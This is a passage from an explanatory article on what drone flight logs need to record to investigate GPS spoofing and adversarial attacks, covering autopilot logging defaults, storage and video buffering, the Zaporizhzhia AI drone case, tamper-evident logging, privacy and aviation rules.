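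Choi and colleagues report that RVPlayer found the cause in all their tests without a false positive. Of the 1,194 attacks they count, 1,146 added false GPS data to five recorded car journeys, and only 48 involved drones or small ground vehicles.

The RVPlayer tests also included flights of three real drones in an urban area, with code on board that degraded the GPS data to imitate the effect of tall buildings. There was no attacker. Five flights strayed more than a metre from their route, and RVPlayer correctly attributed all five to GPS.

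RVPlayer saves storage by recording disturbances up to 400 times a second when the model predicts the motion badly, and less often when it predicts well. It records positions and sensor readings only twice a second. This reduced the log's size by more than 90%, with a runtime overhead below 8%.

An attacker could keep the disturbance small to avoid triggering the faster recording rate. This would conceal little of a slow drift, since a false position moving at 0.1 m/s changes by only 5 cm between records half a second apart. But a brief spike in one sensor could fall between two records and leave no direct trace.

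### What autopilots log by default

An investigator usually has only the log that the autopilot was set to keep. By default, the PX4 releases current in 2025 log from when the motors are armed until they are disarmed. The default log includes sensor data, the estimated position, innovations and test ratios, many of them recorded at a reduced rate.

PX4's default log has enough data to show that a sensor disagreed with the state-estimation filter, but not enough to rerun the filter reliably. To make a reliable rerun possible, the user has to select PX4's estimator-replay profile before the flight. This profile records the filter's inputs at their full rate and the times the filter used them. Logging from start-up also helps, because the filter is already running before take-off. PX4's replay supports only one filter at a time, so a drone that normally runs several in parallel would have to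 fly without the protection of the extra filters to record a flight for replay.

ArduPilot's default log begins at arming and includes GPS, barometer and IMU readings, along with the navigation filter's innovations. To rerun the filter on logged data, the user has to enable both LOG_REPLAY and logging before arming. The user can also choose to record every IMU sample.

Turning on every logging option can make the record less complete. Choi and colleagues calculate that logging all message types would take 13.8 GB a day on a PX4 drone and 5.3 GB on an ArduPilot one. The processor also gives flying the aircraft priority over writing to the memory card, so it skips log entries when it is busy. On one real drone, 85.6% of log events were missing after the researchers turned on two detailed logging options. An investigator therefore has to check the log for gaps before treating a lack of recorded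 rejections as evidence that the filter rejected nothing.

The log is also hard to interpret. According to *RESAM* (2022), a study of anomaly detection for small drones, the usual analysis tools focus on common failures, and pilots often have to post their logs on forums to get help.

### Why the fused track is not enough

If the filter accepts a false GPS position, its recorded track can look like a perfect flight. Take the earlier example of a hovering drone whose autopilot flies west to cancel a false eastward drift of 0.5 m/s:

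| Time since the attack began | True position | GPS position | Position in the fused track |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | About 30 m west | About 1 m east | At the hover point |
| 10 minutes | About 300 m west | About 1 m east | At the hover point |

The fused track and the GPS readings both look like a steady hover, so the remaining evidence of the attack is the innovation, which stays near 1 m and always points east.

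A single innovation of 1 m is weak evidence of an attack when the noise is 0.8 m, but an investigator can average over the whole flight. Five minutes at five readings a second gives 1,500 innovations. If their errors were independent, the average would be uncertain by only 2 cm. GPS errors tend to persist, but even if there were only one independent error every 30 seconds, the average of the ten errors would be uncertain by 25 cm, a quarter of a 1 m offset. An investigator can also tolerate more false alarms than an autopilot can, because a false alarm after the flight only requires extra analysis.

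This evidence is weaker if the attacker also falsifies velocity, because the innovations are then smaller. In that case, the investigator needs raw readings from a sensor that the filter did not use or gave little weight, such as a camera or an airspeed sensor. On a drone with only GPS and an IMU, the location of the wreck may be the best evidence.

The log should keep rejected readings as well as accepted ones. If the GPS position jumps 60 m and the filter rejects it for seven seconds before resetting, the rejected readings show that the conflict came before the reset. A log of only accepted readings would show a gap followed by a new position, which a temporary loss of signal could also cause.

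If the log contains the filter's inputs at full rate, an investigator can rerun the filter without GPS or with a smaller gate. The rerun shows what the filter would have estimated from the same readings, but not where the drone would have flown, because a different estimate would have changed the motor commands and therefore the later readings. Reconstructing that flight path requires a simulation like RVPlayer's.

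A GPS receiver calculates its position from measurements of each satellite's signal. Storing those measurements as well as the position would allow further tests. For example, signals from a single nearby transmitter may all arrive with similar strength, whereas signals from real satellites low in the sky are usually weaker than those from satellites overhead.

### Detecting spoofing without GPS data

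Researchers at East Texas A&M University tested whether a drone's other flight data could reveal GPS spoofing. They used a public dataset of 96 real flights, 42 of them normal and 54 under controlled spoofing, according to a university account, *Researchers test AI to detect GPS spoofing in drones* (Harrison, 2026). Some attacks supplied one fixed false position, and others supplied positions that changed over time.

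The researchers removed all GPS-related fields and trained eight models to classify short sequences of flight data as normal or abnormal. They reserved 22 complete flights for testing. Keeping these flights whole matters because neighbouring sequences from one flight are very similar, so a model trained on part of a flight could recognise the rest without learning anything general about spoofing.

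Models pretrained on large collections of other time-series data performed best. One of them, Chronos, scored 97.5% with sequences of ten readings. The score balances the share of abnormal sequences the model detects against the share of its alerts that are correct.

That score would not be good enough for an automatic landing. Suppose the model catches 97.5% of abnormal sequences, 97.5% of its alerts are correct, and half the test sequences are abnormal. It then wrongly flags 2.5% of normal sequences. If each sequence lasts one second, an hour of normal flight produces about 90 false alarms. An investigator could look for long runs of alerts instead, but the score for single sequences does not show how well that would work.

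The test also covers few flights. If the reserved flights had the same mix as the full dataset, about ten were normal. Even if the model had raised no false alarms on those ten, the true rate could still be as high as one flight in four.

The remaining data may still depend on GPS after the GPS fields are removed. Harrison describes the inputs as the drone's speed, direction and elapsed time. If the speed came from the state estimator, it could already contain the false GPS data. The model might also detect how a drone manoeuvres after a sudden jump in the false position, which would make it less useful against spoofing that shifts the position slowly. The researchers have so far analysed only recorded flights and plan to run the checks during flight next.

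### How much storage raw data needs

Raw data from most navigation sensors takes little space. An IMU has six channels (three accelerometers and three gyroscopes). With 4 bytes per value and 1,000 readings a second, it produces:

6 × 4 × 1,000 × 3,600 = 86 MB an hour

Video is far larger. A 1080p image has 1,920 × 1,080 pixels, so at 1.5 bytes per pixel and 30 frames a second, an hour of uncompressed video takes:

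1,920 × 1,080 × 1.5 × 30 × 3,600 = 336 GB

The table adds rough estimates for other data:

| Data | Assumption | Storage per hour |
|---|---|---|
| IMU | 1,000 readings a second | 86 MB |
| GPS position and velocity | 100 bytes, 5 times a second | 2 MB |
| Measurements of individual satellites | 12 satellites, 40 bytes each, 5 times a second | 9 MB |
| Innovations, test ratios and rejection flags | 20 quantities, 12 bytes each, 10 times a second | 9 MB |
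| One uncompressed video frame a second | 3.1 MB per frame | 11 GB |
| Full uncompressed video | 30 frames a second | 336 GB |

The recorded data, excluding video, comes to about 106 MB an hour, so a 64 GB memory card would hold about 600 hours of it. The same card would hold about 11 minutes of full video. Saving space is therefore a poor reason to omit raw navigation data, though storing every camera image is difficult.

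### Saving video only around an event

A drone can keep recent video in a buffer that it continually overwrites, and save the video permanently only when an event triggers a save. If each save covers the 30 seconds before the event and the 10 seconds after, it takes 3.7 GB, so a 64 GB card holds 17 events. The drone needs 2.8 GB of memory to buffer the 30 seconds before an event, and storage that can accept the data quickly.

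Useful triggers for saving sensor data include a test ratio above 1, a filter reset, an override, and a conflict between two sensors. But an attack that passes every check sets off none of these triggers, so the drone overwrites the evidence. The *FlyTrap* umbrella, for instance, drew drones closer without causing any conflict between navigation sensors.

Designers can reduce this risk by making the recording triggers more sensitive than the checks that control the aircraft. Park and Yoo's monitor for slow GPS drift could serve as one such trigger. It raises roughly one false alarm every 15 minutes, so the recorder would save about four false events an hour, or 15 GB. Saving one uncompressed frame every second regardless of triggers would take another 11 GB an hour and preserve some evidence of attacks that set off no trigger.

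An attacker could also fill the card by repeatedly triggering event recordings. If the drone then deletes the oldest event, it may lose the start of the attack. Locking the first few events against deletion would prevent this, and the small continuous log would still cover the rest of the flight.

### Why compression can erase the attack

Lossy compression makes video much smaller by discarding detail that people hardly notice. It typically divides an image into small blocks, describes each block as a sum of coarse and fine patterns, and rounds the strength of each pattern. If strengths are rounded to the nearest multiple of 20, a fine pattern with a strength of 7 disappears because its strength rounds to 0. A pattern with a strength of 12 is exaggerated because its strength rounds to 20.

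Some adversarial inputs depend on faint, fine detail that video compression can remove. If an investigator runs the perception model on the compressed video, the model may correctly label a scene that it mislabeled in flight. The investigator could then look for a software fault that never existed. Compression can also change a harmless image enough that the model mislabels it in the replay, even though it labeled the image correctly in flight.

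Large printed patterns are more likely to survive compression, since they have to work at various distances and through a real camera. Investigators can test this for a suspected object by photographing it, compressing the image as the drone does, and comparing the model's outputs before and after compression.

Even the 336 GB video has lost some colour detail. At 1.5 bytes per pixel, the format stores the brightness of every pixel but only one colour value for each group of four. Full colour at 3 bytes per pixel would take 672 GB an hour.

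The most useful image to keep is the exact one the perception model received, after any cropping and resizing. A 640 × 640 image in full colour takes 1.2 MB, about 40% of a 1080p frame at 1.5 bytes per pixel. Lossless compression can reduce this further. The log should also include the model's output, confidence score and version, because a later version might label the same image differently.

### What investigators recovered in Zaporizhzhia

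On 6 July 2026, a Russian Molniya attack drone exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, and killed three people. Ukrainian commanders and the forensic team say operators sent it towards the station and on-board software then chose the exact target, according to *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*, a Tom's Hardware article that relays a New York Times investigation. The drone failed to clear an apartment building and hit a wall.

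There is no indication that anybody spoofed the drone's sensors or showed it an adversarial object. The case is useful here because investigators could read some of the drone's data, and each item supports a different conclusion:

| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No radio antennas or transmissions | No pilot was steering by radio | The drone could have been flying to fixed coordinates |
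| An Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer suited to image recognition | The drone could run a perception model | Which software it ran |
| Stored images of the terrain | The software could navigate by camera | Whether it did so on this flight |
| Code listing the kinds of object to attack | The software could select a target such as a propane tank | What it detected on 6 July |

Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, calls the Nvidia module the best evidence that Russia was experimenting with autonomous AI, according to Antena 3's *„Vom trăi într-un film «Terminator». Nu e o glumă*. But DroneXL's *Nvidia Chip Guided the Russian AI Drone That Killed Three Ukrainians* (2026) argues that a chip proves only that the hardware was there, and that the proof of what it was doing comes from readable code.

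The code is stronger evidence than the chip, but DroneXL concludes too much from it. A list of target classes shows what the software could recognise, not what it recognised on a particular flight. Officials reflect this uncertainty by describing the propane tanks only as the most likely target.

Reports differ on which drones the data came from. Tom's Hardware reports that investigators recovered unencrypted modules from this attack and from intact test drones, while The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* refers to modules in the wreckage of other drones. The difference matters because code from another drone of the same type is good evidence of the design but weaker evidence of what was installed on the drone used in this attack.

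None of these accounts describes recovered camera images or a record of the model's outputs. Such data could show whether the software had selected a tank or detected the building, and with what confidence. They could also help measure how well the sheeting around the city's propane tanks works, because wreckage alone cannot establish whether the sheeting caused a drone to miss.

### Encryption, tampering and crash damage

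Investigators could read the Zaporizhzhia modules because the data was not encrypted. Encryption would protect an operator's routes and software if someone else recovered the drone, but it could also lock out accident investigators.

A drone can encrypt its log with a public key while the matching private key stays on the ground, so someone who finds the drone can't read the log. An operator could withhold the private key to hide a mistake, so a regulator might require an independent body to hold a copy. Maps and perception models are harder to protect, because the drone has to decrypt them to use them in flight.

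Encryption alone does not show whether somebody has altered or deleted part of the log. A chain of hashes can help. A hash is a short fingerprint of a block of data, and each new hash also includes the previous one:

new hash = H(new block of data, previous hash)

Changing one GPS reading in a hash-chained log changes every later hash. Someone who controls the whole log could recalculate the chain, so the drone should also send the hashes to an independent party during the flight. At 32 bytes a second, this takes about 115 KB an hour. The method can show that nobody changed the log afterwards, but it can't show that the readings were true, because a spoofed GPS position also gets a valid hash.

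The data also has to survive the crash. Kim and colleagues assume that investigators can recover the full log, and Choi and colleagues assume that they can reach the drone and that the attacker cannot alter the log directly. These assumptions often fail. Fire or impact can destroy a memory card, and a sudden loss of power can erase the last seconds of data if the drone has not yet saved them to the card. Those seconds may include the false reading that caused the crash.

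Airliners carry protected recorders, but these are too heavy for most small drones. A cheaper option is to keep a second copy of the data in another part of the aircraft, with a small backup power supply to finish writing if the main power fails. A drone with a good radio link could also transmit its most important data. The raw IMU data needs about 0.2 megabits a second, while the uncompressed video needs almost 750.

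Georgia Tech researchers are working on cases where a crash has destroyed the on-board computer. Their tool, FIRA, is meant to establish whether the crash resulted from a poisoned model, one that an attacker manipulated during training so that a hidden trigger causes an error. In such a case, even a complete set of sensor readings would show only what the trigger looked like, so investigators would also need to examine the model.

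### Privacy

Raw camera footage also shows people, homes and gardens along the route. Blurring faces or reducing the resolution is the usual way to protect privacy, but it can destroy evidence, as compression can. For example, if a drone followed a person with a patterned umbrella, the investigator would need the unblurred pattern.

An operator could keep the original images encrypted, delete them after a few days if no incident occurs, and use blurred copies for routine work. Saving video only around events protects privacy further, because most people the drone passes never appear in a permanent recording. Navigation data contains no images, but a precise flight path can still reveal whose home received a delivery.

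### What the rules require

Aviation rules for small drones mostly concern identification, maintenance and reporting, not raw sensor data. In the United States, Part 107 of the FAA's regulations covers most small commercial drones and does not require a flight recorder. Flying beyond visual line of sight under Part 107 requires a waiver, which may add conditions.

In August 2025, the FAA proposed a separate set of rules, Part 108, for routine flights beyond visual line of sight. The proposal alone does not require operators to keep raw data, because their recording duties depend on the final text and on when each requirement takes effect.

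The FAA's Remote ID rules require most drones to broadcast their identity, position, altitude and velocity every second, but not to store the sensor readings behind those values. If GPS spoofing has corrupted the drone's position, the broadcast position can be false too. A receiver on the ground could still reveal the problem, because the signal has a limited range. If the receiver picks up a drone that reports a position 50 km away, either the position is false or somebody has faked the broadcast.

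The NTSB's rules require the operator to preserve existing recordings after a serious accident, but they do not require the operator to create a log.

EU Implementing Regulation 2019/947 requires operators in the "specific" category, which includes many flights beyond visual line of sight, to keep information on their operations and any unusual technical events for at least three years. An individual authorisation can require more. The general duty does not mention raw sensor data, so an operator could comply by keeping a flight list and an incident report, even after deleting the IMU readings.

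ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, has adopted a new part of its Annex 6 that covers remotely piloted aircraft on international flights and is due to apply from November 2026. National rules will still govern most delivery and survey drones, which fly within one country. For the larger aircraft that the annex covers, how useful a recorder is after a suspected attack will depend on whether it stores each sensor's output or only the value that the flight computer used.
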